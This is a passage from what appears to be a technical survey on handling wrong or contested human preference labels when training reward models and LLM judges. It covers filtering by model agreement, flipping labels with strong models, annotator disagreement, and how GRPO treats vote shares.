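| 60% | 44% | 73% | 14.3% |

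An ensemble can be more accurate than the labels it learned from, because random errors partly cancel out in training. This is much less likely on hard pairs, such as those decided by a subtle factual error. An ensemble that is 90% accurate overall may be only 60% accurate on them, and the filter will then discard mostly correct labels.

Zhang and colleagues measured how often a filter of this kind removes labels they had not flipped. They flipped 40% of the labels at random and flagged the 40% of pairs with the highest loss after training. Of the flagged pairs, 83% had flipped labels under their method and 78% under ordinary training. The other 17% and 22% had not been flipped, though some of these labels may have been wrong from the start. Because they flagged as many pairs as they had flipped, the filter missed one flipped label for every unflipped label it flagged. Under their method,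 about 11% of the unflagged pairs still had flipped labels.

A real dataset would probably give worse results. With 40% of labels flipped, a filter has many wrong labels to find. The 83% figure implies that the method flagged 83% of the flipped pairs and about 11% of the others. At those rates, in a dataset with 10% wrong labels, only 45% of the flagged labels would be wrong. Random flips are also easier to spot than human mistakes, because many of them fall on clear pairs, while human mistakes cluster on close ones.

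Filtering by agreement may make judges worse at the hard chat questions in RewardBench. With 40% of labels flipped, the full method scored 34.9% on these questions after training on HH-RLHF, compared with 44.1% for ordinary training, even though the full method's overall score was higher. After training on Skywork-Reward, it scored 54.2%, compared with 59.0% for ordinary training. With no added flips, the differences were below one point. Dropping hard pairs would explain this pattern, but it may not be the only cause, since one method that keeps every pair scored just 30.0% after training on HH-RLHF.

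Shared biases occur in practice. One prompt in *OpenRubrics* asks for a character description in fewer than two paragraphs. Two separately developed judges both chose the longer response, which broke the limit, and one wrote that both responses respected it. In an example from *CDRRM*, a model without a rubric preferred a long summary that stopped mid-sentence and praised it as comprehensive. These models would have rejected the correct labels on both pairs if they had been used to filter a dataset.

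An invented dataset of 100 pairs shows the effect of such a bias. The better response leads by 3 points of quality in 60 pairs and by 1 point in the other 40. In each group, the better response is the longer one in half of the pairs. Annotators mislabel 10% of the pairs in every group. All ten reward models measure quality perfectly, except that they add 1.6 points to the longer response. The filter drops every pair with a negative mean margin.

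| Pairs | Right labels kept | Right labels dropped | Wrong labels kept | Wrong labels dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gap, longer response better (30) | 27 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Large gap, shorter response better (30) | 27 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Small gap, longer response better (20) | 18 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Small gap, shorter response better (20) | 0 | 18 | 2 | 0 |

In the last row, the filter drops a correct label, which has a margin of 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, and keeps a wrong label, which has a margin of +0.6.

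Filtering lowers the share of wrong labels from 10% to 2.7%, but 18 of the 26 labels it drops were right. The longer response is the labelled winner in all 20 close pairs that remain, compared with half of the close pairs before filtering. A judge trained on this set would learn to choose the longer response whenever the two are close in quality. Held-out scoring would not help if the bias came from the base model, and the spread would not reveal the bias, because all ten models add the same 1.6 points.

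A developer could detect this bias by comparing response lengths. The labelled winner is the shorter response in 23 of the 26 dropped pairs but only 27 of the 74 kept ones. A bias towards a confident tone or plausible-looking code is harder to measure, and people would have to carefully review a random sample of the dropped pairs to find it.

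## Relabelling and flipping with strong models

A developer who suspects that a label is wrong can flip it instead of dropping the pair. Training then rewards the correct verdict if the label was wrong, but the incorrect verdict if the label was right. Flipping therefore helps only when enough of the suspected labels are wrong, and that share is hard to know.

### When flipping beats dropping

If 70% of the suspected labels are wrong, flipping them all leaves 30% wrong, while dropping them removes the errors but also the training pairs. By the earlier calculation, a group with a share $q$ of wrong labels retains $1-2q$ of its useful signal, which is −0.4 here. Flipping changes this to $2q-1$, or +0.4. Dropped pairs contribute zero, so flipping gives a better average update than dropping whenever $q$ is above 50%.

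The real threshold is higher because the wrong labels that remain after flipping add variance to the updates. In this example, a filter flags 250 of 1,000 pairs, and 10% of the other 750 labels are wrong. The table shows how many clean pairs would be as informative as each resulting set.

| Flagged labels that are wrong | Keep them | Drop them | Flip them | Flip them at the best reduced weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
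| 50% | 360 | 480 | 360 | 480 |
| 60% | 303 | 480 | 423 | 490 |
| 70% | 250 | 480 | 490 | 520 |
| 80% | 203 | 480 | 563 | 570 |
| 90% | 160 | 480 | 640 | 640 |

Flipping becomes better than dropping at about 69%, so the two are almost equal at 70%. Giving the flipped pairs less weight (half, in the 70% row) makes them useful at any share above 50%.

Flipping every label that a model disagrees with replaces the human labels with the model's choices, so the error rate becomes the model's own. Suppose 20% of the human labels are wrong, the model is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Flipping then exchanges one set of labels with 20% errors for another. Dropping the disagreements would leave 68% of the pairs, with 5.9% errors. For every 100 original pairs, that is equivalent to 53 clean pairs, compared with 36 after flipping. Under these assumptions, flipping all the disagreements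 is better than dropping them only if the model is right more than about 91% of the time.

A judge may also gain less from a flipped pair than the table suggests. Language models often prefer the same responses, so a judge in training may already favour the one the relabelling model chose. If all its rollouts match the flipped label, the advantages are zero, and flipping the pair has the same effect as dropping it. Flipping therefore affects training mainly on pairs where the judge's rollouts are split, and the relabelling model is also more likely to be wrong on those pairs.

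### Verified examples in Skywork-Reward-V2

The largest published use of flipping is in Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of scalar reward models. Liu and colleagues collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and used a small amount of careful human work to guide large-scale automatic labelling.

The first stage ran for eight rounds and gathered about a million pairs. For each pair, a language model described the task, how objective and how controversial the preference was, what a good answer needed, and how to judge this particular case. Human annotators then verified a seed set with these notes in front of them. They had to use a search engine for factual claims and have code executed to check that it worked. They could consult language models but not leave the decision to them. Each round then had three steps:

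1. Train a reward model on the pairs that language models had labelled, and test it on the human-verified ones.
2. For each verified pair, fetch similar pairs from the unverified pool: eight if the reward model got the verified pair wrong, and fewer the more confident it was in the right answer. A probability of 0.6 for the right answer brings in four pairs, and 0.9 brings in one.
3. Have several strong language models label the new pairs, with similar human-verified pairs in the prompt as examples. Each model judges repeatedly, and a vote within and then across models decides.

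The second stage used no human annotators. It kept a pair if the best reward model from the first stage agreed with the pair's label. Otherwise, the language models judged the pair again, still with verified examples in the prompt. Liu and colleagues also trained a separate "gold" reward model on human-verified pairs alone. In this check, a pair passed only if its original label agreed with the gold model and with either the language models or the best reward model. About five million pairs passed without new annotation.

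The process kept 26 million pairs and discarded 14 million. Liu and colleagues then reversed labels in the discarded pool and trained an experimental 8-billion-parameter model on both the kept and flipped pairs. It averaged 88.6% over seven benchmarks, compared with 85.8% for the same base model trained on the kept pairs alone. Adding flipped pairs also helped in every round on an earlier, smaller version of the dataset.

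This is the most direct comparison of flipping with dropping, and it favours flipping. By the calculation above, the result suggests that well over half of the reversed labels had been wrong, although the flipped pairs also made the training set larger. Flipping also did not seem to teach a preference for style, since accuracy on the hardest style setting of RM-Bench rose from 86.5% to 93.5%.

The experiment provides only limited evidence about human votes. Liu and colleagues put all the originally human-labelled pairs into the first stage, so most of the flips must have overturned labels that did not come from people. They also write that they lacked the budget to check the flipped pool rigorously, and that it may contain noisy preferences.

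Their smaller experiments show how much human verification contributed. In the first round, filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the average score by only 0.1 points over the seed data, whereas human curation raised it by 2.3. Adding verified examples to the models' prompts raised the average score by 0.9 points over unaided model labelling.

How the annotators worked mattered just as much. Those who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the seed model by 0.4 points, less than the 0.6-point difference between the subsets they labelled. The gain was 1.1 points with the written notes and 3.2 with search engines and other tools. Ordinary preference labels are made under conditions close to the first. A relabelling model that also only reads the two responses may miss the same things, while one that runs the code has information the original annotators lacked.

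### Reversing a quarter of the human labels

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, trained a scalar reward model on the original human labels of two datasets, then flipped every label to which the model gave a negative score margin. This changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF (about 40,000) and 20% of those in TL;DR, a set of comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts.

To test the result, they trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on each version with direct preference optimization, which doesn't use a judge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then compared each trained model's answers with those of the same model before preference training. The table also includes two of their other runs, one in which GPT-4o labelled every pair and one with the full RLTHF method, which adds targeted corrections to GPT-4o's labels.

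| Labels used for training | Win rate, HH-RLHF (%) | Win rate, TL;DR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original human labels | 51.0 | 59.4 |
| Human labels, negative margins flipped | 55.7 | 60.2 |
| GPT-4o labels throughout | 49.2 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o labels with targeted corrections | 58.1 | 62.3 |

With 4,000 test prompts per dataset, the 4.7-point gain on HH-RLHF is too large to be sampling error in the test, but the 0.8-point gain on TL;DR could be. Xu and colleagues conclude that flipping corrected more labels than it made wrong. That is plausible for HH-RLHF, whose labels are especially noisy, but they did not try training with the suspected pairs removed, which might have worked as well or better. The evaluator was also a language model, so labels closer to a model's preferences could have raised the win rate even where people would disagree.

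GPT-4o's labels did worse than the original human labels on HH-RLHF, though only by 1.8 points. Flipping worked better with a much smaller reward model trained on the dataset's own human labels. That model reversed labels that conflicted with the general pattern of the others, while GPT-4o followed a short written description of a helpful, honest and harmless answer.

The full method trains a reward model on GPT-4o's labels and ranks the pairs by the model's score margin. It automatically flips the labels of pairs with the most negative margins, sends those with the next most negative margins to people for labelling, and repeats with a new reward model. With human labels for 6% of HH-RLHF, the reward model's accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6%.

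The method needed human labels. In a version that started from the weaker GPT-4o mini, five rounds without them raised accuracy only from 75.0% to 75.7%, compared with 87.7% for the full method. A model that revises labels based on its own training has no new information about what people prefer.

These accuracy figures depend on the flipped labels, which Xu and colleagues used as the correct answers in all their experiments and as the source of the "human" corrections. When they report that RLTHF outperforms fully human annotation, they are comparing it with the flipped set in the second row of the table, where a quarter of the annotators' labels had already been reversed using a reward model.

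### Flipping only the lowest margins

Some labels with negative margins are more likely to be wrong than others. In the earlier ten-model study of HH-RLHF, GPT-4 disagreed with most of the human labels with the lowest margins, but with slightly fewer than half of those near zero. If GPT-4 was roughly right, flipping the labels with the lowest margins would fix more errors than it introduced, while flipping those near zero would introduce slightly more than it fixed.

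Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DT2IT-MRM*, use a rule of this kind for scalar reward models that evaluate answers about images. Several reward models score each pair in an existing dataset, and the method flips only the half of the negative-margin pairs with the lowest margins. It then rechecks every label, including the flipped ones. If the current reward model's preference matches the label, the pair stays. If not, several multimodal language models compare the responses in both orders and decide the label by majority vote. If the vote is tied, the method removes the pair.

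Zhang and colleagues began with 470,000 pairs of their own. For most of these, GPT-5.2 had scored the responses with a reference answer in its prompt, as a precaution in case it could not solve the problem itself. They then added five public datasets.

| Training data | Pairs | Overall accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial data only | 470,000 | 79.4 |
| With the public datasets, uncurated | 942,000 | 75.5 |
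| With the public datasets, curated | 929,000 | 80.5 |

The curated set has only about 13,000 fewer pairs than the uncurated one, so most of the five-point difference must come from changed labels. The gain over leaving the public datasets out is just 1.1 points, so relabelling turned harmful data into slightly useful data. Zhang and colleagues did not test the flipping step separately from the later votes, so its share of the improvement is unknown.

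The result reversed on one of their three benchmarks, MM-RLHF-RewardBench, where the model trained on uncurated data scored 92.9% and the one trained on curated data scored 89.4%. The gap is only six of 170 examples. But the benchmark comes from the same project as MM-RLHF, a human-ranked dataset that was one of the five they relabelled, and a small loss there would be expected if relabelling had overruled some genuine human preferences.

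### Disagreement does not show who is wrong

Two recent experiments measured how often a strong model agrees with people. In one, Driss and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash relabel all their Arena comparisons, and it chose the same response as the human voter on 68% of them. They then trained small scalar reward models on 45,000 human labels, on 110,000 Gemini labels for other pairs, and on both together. When every pair had equal weight, training on the human labels alone gave the lowest loss on unseen comparisons, even though there were fewer than half as many human labels as Gemini labels. The mixture did best only after they learned a separate weight for each pair.

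This comparison somewhat favours the human labels, because the 547 votes in the test set come from the same website. A model trained on one consistent labeller may also learn larger margins, which raise its Bradley–Terry loss whenever a voter in the test set disagrees. The result shows that Gemini's labels are a poor substitute for human labels when predicting Arena votes, but not which set of labels has more mistakes.

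Huang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *VA-Judger*, found a clearer limit while training a judge with GRPO to compare short videos with sound. In a trial on 200 easy pairs, with clips from generators of clearly different quality, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people 80% of the time. On 200 hard pairs, with both clips from the same generator and prompt, agreement was 60%, though with a sample that size the true figure could be anywhere from 53% to 67%. Huang and colleagues therefore had people label all 9,146 hard pairs.

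If each pair has one right answer and the errors are independent, the agreement rate and the accuracy of the human labels together determine how often the human label is wrong when the two disagree:

| Human labels that are right | Disputed labels that are wrong, Arena (68% agreement) | Disputed labels that are wrong, hard videos (60% agreement) |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90% | 56% |
| 75% | 68% | 44% |
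| 80% | 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 23% | 16% |

With the same 68% agreement, flips could be nearly always right or mostly wrong. In every row, flips on the hard videos would be right less often than the roughly 70% needed in the earlier example. The calculation also ignores differences in taste. Two people might agree on only 60% or 65% of such close pairs, and then neither Gemini's choices nor the human votes they contradict would be errors.

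### Writing a justification for a known label

A strong model can also keep the label and write reasoning that leads to it. RM-R1 used such judgments for fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues first had Claude 3.7 Sonnet judge the pairs, and its verdict disagreed with the label in about 25% of cases. They then gave these pairs and their labels to OpenAI's o3 and asked for reasoning that reached the labelled answer. Roughly 2,200 of the about 8,700 judgments were repaired this way.

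The repair can supply an argument that Claude missed if the label is right, but if the label is wrong, o3 has to argue for the worse response, much like the rubric writer in *OpenRubrics*. If the annotators overlooked a factual error, o3 must ignore it or play it down in the new judgment. The judge learns to produce this reasoning from the prompt and the two responses, without the label, as if the reasoning had led to the verdict.

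Fine-tuning on such an example can do more damage than a wrong label does in reinforcement learning. GRPO can reinforce only what the judge already samples, and a judge that reliably notices the error would rarely choose B. Fine-tuning trains the judge to imitate every word of the supplied text, and the updates are largest for words the judge considered unlikely, so it can teach the judge a bad argument that the judge would not have found by itself. Once such arguments appear in the judge's rollouts, reinforcement learning rewards them whenever they lead to a verdict that matches another wrong label.

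Sending only the mismatches for repair also concentrates the wrong labels. With 75% agreement and independent errors, if 10% of all labels were wrong, 33% of the repaired judgments (about 700) would favor the worse response. If 20% were wrong, the share would be 73%. RM-R1's real figure is probably lower, because Chen and colleagues used a cleaned dataset that includes mathematics and code with checkable answers.

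Huang and colleagues handled mismatches more cautiously. Gemini scored both clips on five aspects, such as audio quality and match to the prompt, and explained its scores. They kept a judgment for fine-tuning only if its verdict matched the human choice and it gave the preferred clip a higher score on every aspect the annotator had named as a reason. Of the 9,146 hard pairs, 4,436 produced a usable judgment. Nearly all the hard pairs, including most of those without a usable judgment, went into reinforcement learning with their human labels, where the judge had to generate its own reasoning.

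The finished judge agreed with people on 66% of 250 new hard pairs, compared with 55% for its base model using the same written procedure. Huang and colleagues did not train a version on Gemini's choices, so they did not measure the benefit of returning to human labels. A drawback of their selection is that the judge learns to reason mainly from pairs on which Gemini and the annotators agree.

### Whose preferences the judge learns

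A better relabelling model corrects more mistakes on questions with a right answer, but on questions of taste it only changes whose preference the label records. Driss and colleagues instructed Gemini to consider depth and detail, among other criteria. An Arena voter who wanted a short answer and chose one has made no mistake, but Gemini's label might still reverse the choice. A judge trained with a verdict reward would then learn to match Gemini's preference every time on similar pairs.

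Flipping also amplifies any bias in the relabelling model. In the earlier invented dataset, where all the reward models favoured longer responses, dropping the flagged pairs reduced the share of wrong labels from 10% to 2.7%. Flipping them instead would raise it to 20%, because most of the flagged labels were right. The longer response would then be labelled the winner in all 40 close pairs, wrongly in half of them. Dropping the flagged pairs leaves the judge with too few examples of a shorter response winning, but flipping them also trains it on examples in which a longer, worse response wins.

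The usual benchmarks would largely miss such a change in taste. Liu and colleagues used notes on objectivity and controversy to vary and guide the annotation, but a developer could also use such notes to limit this problem. The developer could allow flips only on pairs with an objective answer, preferably after running the code or looking up the fact, and keep the original voters' choices on matters of taste.

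The developer could also have people review some of the flipped pairs to estimate $q$ instead of guessing it. If reviewers with proper tools checked 100 randomly chosen flips and found that 70 of the original labels were wrong, the true share would probably lie between 61% and 79%. The developer would need a separate sample for each kind of pair, because most flips in one category, such as creative writing, could be mistakes even if the overall figure were good.

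## What the discarded pairs contain, and ways to keep them

Filtering and relabelling mostly rest on the assumption that disagreement indicates a bad label. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined the causes of disagreement in two datasets and found errors in only a minority of cases.

### Why annotators disagreed

The first dataset, MultiPref, has about 10,000 pairs, each judged by four annotators who picked a response or called a tie and marked each preference as slight or significant. The second, HelpSteer2, has about 12,000 pairs, including those that the public release leaves out because of high disagreement. Its annotators rated each response separately, so Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point difference between ratings as a slight preference and a larger one as significant.

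A pair counted as diverging if annotators preferred different responses and at least one of the preferences was significant. This applied to 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Annotators significantly preferred opposite responses in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

Zhang and colleagues then read samples of these pairs and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories in four classes. A pair can have several causes, so the categories' shares add up to more than 100%.

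| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref (%) | HelpSteer2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | the prompt has more than one valid reading | 20 | 22 |
| Response style | length and detail | 38 | 44 |
| Response style | format | 20 | 32 |
| Response style | aesthetic taste | 14 | 22 |
| Response style | technical complexity | 10 | 10 |
| Refusals | safety | 16 | 0 |
| Refusals | the model's capabilities | 4 | 4 |
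| Refusals | complying or refusing | 5 | 4 |
| Refusals | one kind of refusal or another | 20 | 0 |
| Errors | false statements, broken output and other errors | 14 | 24 |

One user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described the server's virtues, and the other imitated its command prompt. Another user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift and got a 356-word answer and a 53-word answer. Careful review would not settle which response is better in either case, because neither user made clear what they wanted.

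Zhang and colleagues conclude that factors such as length, complexity and underspecified prompts influenced more than 75% of the disagreements. The exact shares are uncertain. They developed the categories on 100 pairs from each dataset and checked them on 50 more, where three of the researchers agreed only moderately on the causes (kappa of 0.59 and 0.58). Their definition of disagreement also excludes pairs where every preference was slight, so the samples contain few of the close calls that a filter for ties removes.

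Even so, diverging pairs that involve errors make up a similar share of both datasets. Multiplying the share of pairs that diverge by the share of those that involve errors gives 5.5% of all pairs in MultiPref and 5.8% in HelpSteer2. A filter that dropped every diverging pair would remove about six error-free pairs for each pair with an error in MultiPref, and about three in HelpSteer2.

### How models treat divided pairs

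In theory, a scalar reward model can represent disagreement as a small margin between the scores of two responses. Zhang and colleagues tested whether this happens, using 8-billion-parameter Llama models and 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. They measured how well small margins identified divided pairs, meaning those with significant preferences on both sides. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen divided pair has a smaller margin than a randomly chosen agreed pair, so guessing scores 0.5.

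Every standard model scored between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing. Training on each annotator's vote instead of the majority label did not help. Two larger public reward models did no better on MultiPref.

Models trained on the full set of votes to predict a mean and a variance for each response's score reached 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, with almost no change in how often they picked the preferred response. A model that predicted the distribution of ratings reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2. That is better than guessing, but a filter built on this model would still confuse many divided pairs with agreed ones.

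A judge that was prompted rather than trained on these votes could declare a tie, but in MultiPref it picked a winner about as often on diverging pairs (73.8%) as on agreed ones (73.1%). In HelpSteer2, it picked a winner on 57.3% of diverging pairs and 64.6% of agreed ones.

It also favoured responses that complied with sensitive requests over those that refused, choosing the former 68% of the time and the latter 18%. Among refusals, it favoured those that encouraged the user to seek professional help. When prompts were underspecified, it gave responses that covered several readings an average of 8.5 out of 10, and those that asked for clarification 6.9. A developer who prefers clarifying questions could reasonably object to that gap.

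### What filtering does to minority tastes

Zhang and colleagues mainly criticise majority labels. If a reward model firmly favours one side of a divided pair, they argue, the language model trained on its scores learns to serve only that side. They accept some filtering, and suggest removing divisive pairs from training or handling them specially. They also recommend that general benchmarks use only pairs with high agreement.

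But filtering by votes can also overrepresent the majority's taste in the labels. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer brief answers to a certain kind of question and 30% prefer detailed ones. As with the hidden bug that 70% of annotators missed, requiring three annotators to agree raises the brief answer's share of the labels from 78% to 93%. A taste shared by 30% of annotators then looks like a rare exception.

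Dropping every such pair would avoid this distortion but would not make the judge neutral. A judge limited to two verdicts must still pick one when given a similar pair after training, and its choice will depend on its base model's tendencies or on what it learned from other pairs. The prompted judge's preference for compliance is one such tendency.

Defenders of filtering can reply that a right-or-wrong reward only rewards the judge for siding with the majority, not for recognising that people differ, so keeping a 60–40 pair only trains false confidence. Under standard GRPO, rewarding the judge in proportion to the votes (0.6 for choosing A and 0.4 for choosing B) trains the judge the same way as the right-or-wrong reward.

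### Why paying the vote share changes nothing

The algebra here was derived for this report and is not a published result. It starts from the usual verdict reward of 1 or 0, which *S2J* (2025) formally defines.

Let $s$ be the share of annotators who prefer A, and pay $s$ for choosing A and $1-s$ for choosing B. Let $z_i$ be 1 if rollout $i$ chooses A and 0 if it chooses B, and let $m$ be the share of the group that chooses A. The reward is then

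$$r_i = (1-s) + (2s-1)\,z_i$$

Its mean and standard deviation over the group are

$$\mathrm{mean}(r) = (1-s) + (2s-1)\,m, \qquad \mathrm{std}(r) = |2s-1|\,\sqrt{m(1-m)}$$

Subtracting the mean removes the constant $1-s$, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of $2s-1$. If most annotators prefer A, what remains is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{(2s-1)(z_i - m)}{|2s-1|\sqrt{m(1-m)}} = \frac{z_i - m}{\sqrt{m(1-m)}}$$

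The expression no longer contains the vote share, and rewards of 1 and 0 give exactly the same expression. Suppose five of eight rollouts choose A. With rewards of 0.6 and 0.4, the mean is 0.525 and the standard deviation is about 0.097, so the advantages are +0.77 and −1.29. With rewards of 1 and 0, the mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.484, which gives the same advantages.

The only exception is an exact split, where both verdicts receive a reward of 0.5, every advantage is zero, and the pair has no effect. Using the vote share as the reward is therefore the same as using majority labels and dropping exact ties.

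Many implementations, including that of Yang, Zhu and colleagues, add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. A constant of 0.0001 would reduce the advantages in this example by about 0.1%.

### Four changes that make the votes count

The simplest change is to subtract a baseline from each reward without dividing by the standard deviation. RLOO, another reinforcement learning algorithm that *S2J* lists as an option for training judges, does this. A second option is to keep standard GRPO and, after the division, multiply each pair's advantages by a weight such as $2s-1$. The table shows the advantages when five of eight rollouts choose A.

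| Method | 60–40 pair, choosing A | 60–40 pair, choosing B | Unanimous pair, choosing A | Unanimous pair, choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of 1 or 0 | +0.77 | −1.29 | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| Vote share | +0.77 | −1.29 | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| Vote share, no division | +0.08 | −0.13 | +0.38 | −0.63 |
| Advantages weighted by $2s-1$ | +0.15 | −0.26 | +0.77 | −1.29 |

Both changes give the 60–40 pair a fifth of the influence of a unanimous pair. A developer could get the same average effect by labelling the pair with a randomly chosen annotator's vote each time it comes up in training, since 60% of the updates would favour A and 40% would favour B. This requires no change to the algorithm, but it makes the updates noisier.

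Giving a contested pair a smaller weight makes the judge learn less from it, but the judge still learns to side with the majority. A penalty for moving away from the starting model can preserve some uncertainty. If the reward is the raw vote share and the penalty coefficient is 0.1, a judge that starts undecided will, after training, pick the majority's choice 88% of the time on a 60–40 pair and more than 99.9% of the time on a unanimous one.

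The recorded vote share is uncertain when there are few votes. If the wider population splits 60–40, three annotators will still all agree 28% of the time, and the pair will get full weight.

The third change is to let the judge declare a tie. With three possible rewards, shifting and scaling can no longer reduce every vote share to the same advantages. The size of the tie reward determines when a tie is the best verdict. If a tie earns 0.5, A still earns more on a 60–40 pair. If a tie earns 0.7, it is the best verdict on that pair, but A is still the best on an 80–20 pair. With a tie reward of 0.7, a group of four verdicts for A, two for B and two ties on the 60–40 pair would have advantages of +0.23 for A, −1.61 for B and +1.15 for a tie.

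However, a fixed tie reward encourages the judge to avoid hard questions. Suppose all the annotators spotted a bug, but the judge is only 60% sure which program contains it. Picking the program it favours would earn an average reward of 0.6, while declaring a tie would earn 0.7. Rewarding ties only when the annotators were divided would reduce this incentive, but the judge could still hedge by declaring a tie whenever it could not tell whether they had agreed.

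A graded verdict lets the judge express how strong a preference is. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) describes a judge that compares how two responses handle private information. It writes a short rationale and a score from −2 to +2, and its target is the mean of the annotators' votes, with a tie counting as zero. This preserves the strength of the overall preference, but two votes of +2 and two of −2 have the same mean as four ties, so the judge learns to give the same score to a pair that sharply divides annotators and one they all rate a tie.

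The fourth change is to have the judge output the probability $q$ that an annotator would prefer A, and to reward it with $1-(q-s)^2$, which is highest when $q$ equals the vote share $s$. On a 60–40 pair, rollouts with $q$ values of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3 would get advantages of −1.00, +1.11, +0.88 and −1.00, so training would discourage the overconfident 0.9 as strongly as the 0.3, which favours the wrong side.

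This works with standard GRPO only if the reward uses the vote share. Suppose each pair has a single vote, and half of the rollouts state 0.6 and half state 0.7. A vote for A gives the 0.7 rollouts an advantage of +1, and a vote for B gives them −1. If 60% of annotators prefer A, their average advantage is +0.2, so training moves the judge toward 0.7 even though 0.6 is correct. Near the true share, a vote for B should count more than a vote for A because it produces a larger difference in reward, but dividing by the standard deviation makes the two votes count equally. Skipping the division restores the correct target.

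### Soft labels and graded feedback in scalar reward models

Published methods for keeping contested pairs mostly apply to scalar reward models. The simplest trains the Bradley–Terry model on soft labels, so that a 60–40 pair has an ideal margin of 0.41 points instead of one that keeps growing. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that this model can express disagreement only by shrinking the margin, so it cannot distinguish two responses that everyone finds similar from two that divide people.

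Adding a variance for each response should separate these cases, but Fang and colleagues prove that comparisons alone cannot determine that variance. If responses A and B have means of 1 and 0, and both have a standard deviation of 1, A wins 76% of the time. Multiplying all means and standard deviations by ten leaves that figure unchanged.

Their solution adds two labels to each response, one for whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and one for whether it exceeds a high threshold. The probabilities of passing the two thresholds give two equations for the two unknowns. An existing reward model or a prompted language model supplies these labels, so no new human work is needed. The table shows the RewardBench accuracy of 3-billion-parameter models trained on two of the paper's four datasets.

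| Training method | MultiPref (%) | HelpSteer3 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 75.9 | 77.7 |
| Soft labels | 71.7 | 79.4 |
| Soft labels and variance | 73.2 | 78.7 |
| Soft labels, variance and threshold labels | 78.4–82.1 | 79.9–83.8 |

Soft labels alone helped on one dataset and hurt on the other. The threshold labels produced a clear gain, but they also drew on the knowledge of strong outside models, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from that. On PPE-P, which tests agreement with human preferences, one version of the full method trained on MultiPref scored 58.2%, below the 59.3% for soft labels alone.

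Soft labels had a clearer benefit when Fang and colleagues used the reward models to train a language model. With majority labels, quality soon fell as the language model learned to exploit the reward model's errors. Fang and colleagues do not report such a rapid decline with soft labels.

Other methods use the strength of a preference. *Beyond Binary Preferences* trains a scalar model to predict the grade of a preference by dividing the range of possible margins into bands. Margins near zero count as ties, and larger margins count as slight or strong preferences. The model learns the boundaries between the bands, so a developer doesn't have to decide how much more a strong preference should count than a slight one. Tied pairs, which the usual filters drop, stay in the training data as examples of ties.

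With Llama 3.1 8B and HelpSteer2, the learned bands raised the average RewardBench score to 84.3%, compared with 72.2% to 80.2% for three simpler ways of using preference strength. On RM-Bench they scored 65.1%, slightly below the 65.7% of the best simpler method. With a Mistral model, the best simpler method scored higher on RewardBench, at 80.0% compared with 77.9%. The learned bands therefore seem useful, but not reliably better than the simpler methods.

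The paper also reports that wrong rankings became much less confident than those of an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. On RewardBench, the average margin of an error fell from 3.8 to 0.5, and the number of errors fell from 433 to 282. Some of the drop in margin may reflect a smaller range of scores overall, because the method penalises large boundaries between bands.

A judge could use the same information by writing a grade and being rewarded for how close it is to the annotators' grade. *PrivacyAlign* uses a similar target. However, the gains from scalar models may not carry over to judges, because a judge must express its uncertainty in words or numbers instead of a margin.

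### Replacing labels as the model improves

Online label refinement, Yang and colleagues' method for mathematics, already works with GRPO. The model trains on the original labels for the first few epochs while the method records the most common answer to each problem. The method then replaces a label with that answer if the answer's share of the rollouts has been rising and it matches the most common answer over the whole history.

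When half of the labels were replaced with the model's own wrong answers, refinement raised the average mathematics score from 35.5% to 41.9%. More than 90% of the answers it selected were correct. With 90% wrong labels, the average score with refinement was only 25.1%, about the same as the untrained model's.

Two standard remedies for noisy labels failed in the same experiments. Label smoothing, which softens every label by the same amount, lowered the score by 0.4 points. Keeping the examples with the smallest loss lowered it by 17.4 points, because under GRPO a small loss often means that all rollouts earned the same reward. Loss-based filters used for scalar reward models may therefore work poorly for a judge.

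Refinement is riskier for a judge than for a model solving mathematics problems. Many rollouts are unlikely to reach the same number by chance, but a judge has only two verdicts, so one always gets at least half of the rollouts. A growing bias can reinforce itself, as when a model filters its own data. The bias is both rising and consistent, so the method will overwrite correct labels that contradict it. A judge that sees each pair only once would also have no history to check.

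### Noise-corrected losses

Some methods estimate how likely each label is to be wrong and adjust the loss accordingly. Two of them apply only to direct preference optimization. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) use features such as response length to estimate the probability that each label was flipped. A label has no effect on training when that probability is 0.5, and above 0.5 the update favours the response labelled as worse.

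*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) adds a separate treatment for ties. It compares the model's current preference with the label and divides each pair between three actions: reinforcing the label, reversing it, and discouraging a strong preference either way. Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, it beat ordinary direct preference optimization in 60.5% of comparisons, and the next-best method did so in 55.5%.

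Most of the benefit seems to come from reversing labels. In one set of tests, the average win rate was 59.0% for the full method, 57.6% without the tie action and 51.6% without the reversal. On MultiPref, the tie action's average weight was only slightly higher for pairs that divided people (0.090) than for unanimous pairs (0.081). The method did better with artificial ties, winning 68.5% of comparisons when Cho and colleagues replaced 30% of the training pairs with pairs of equal score.

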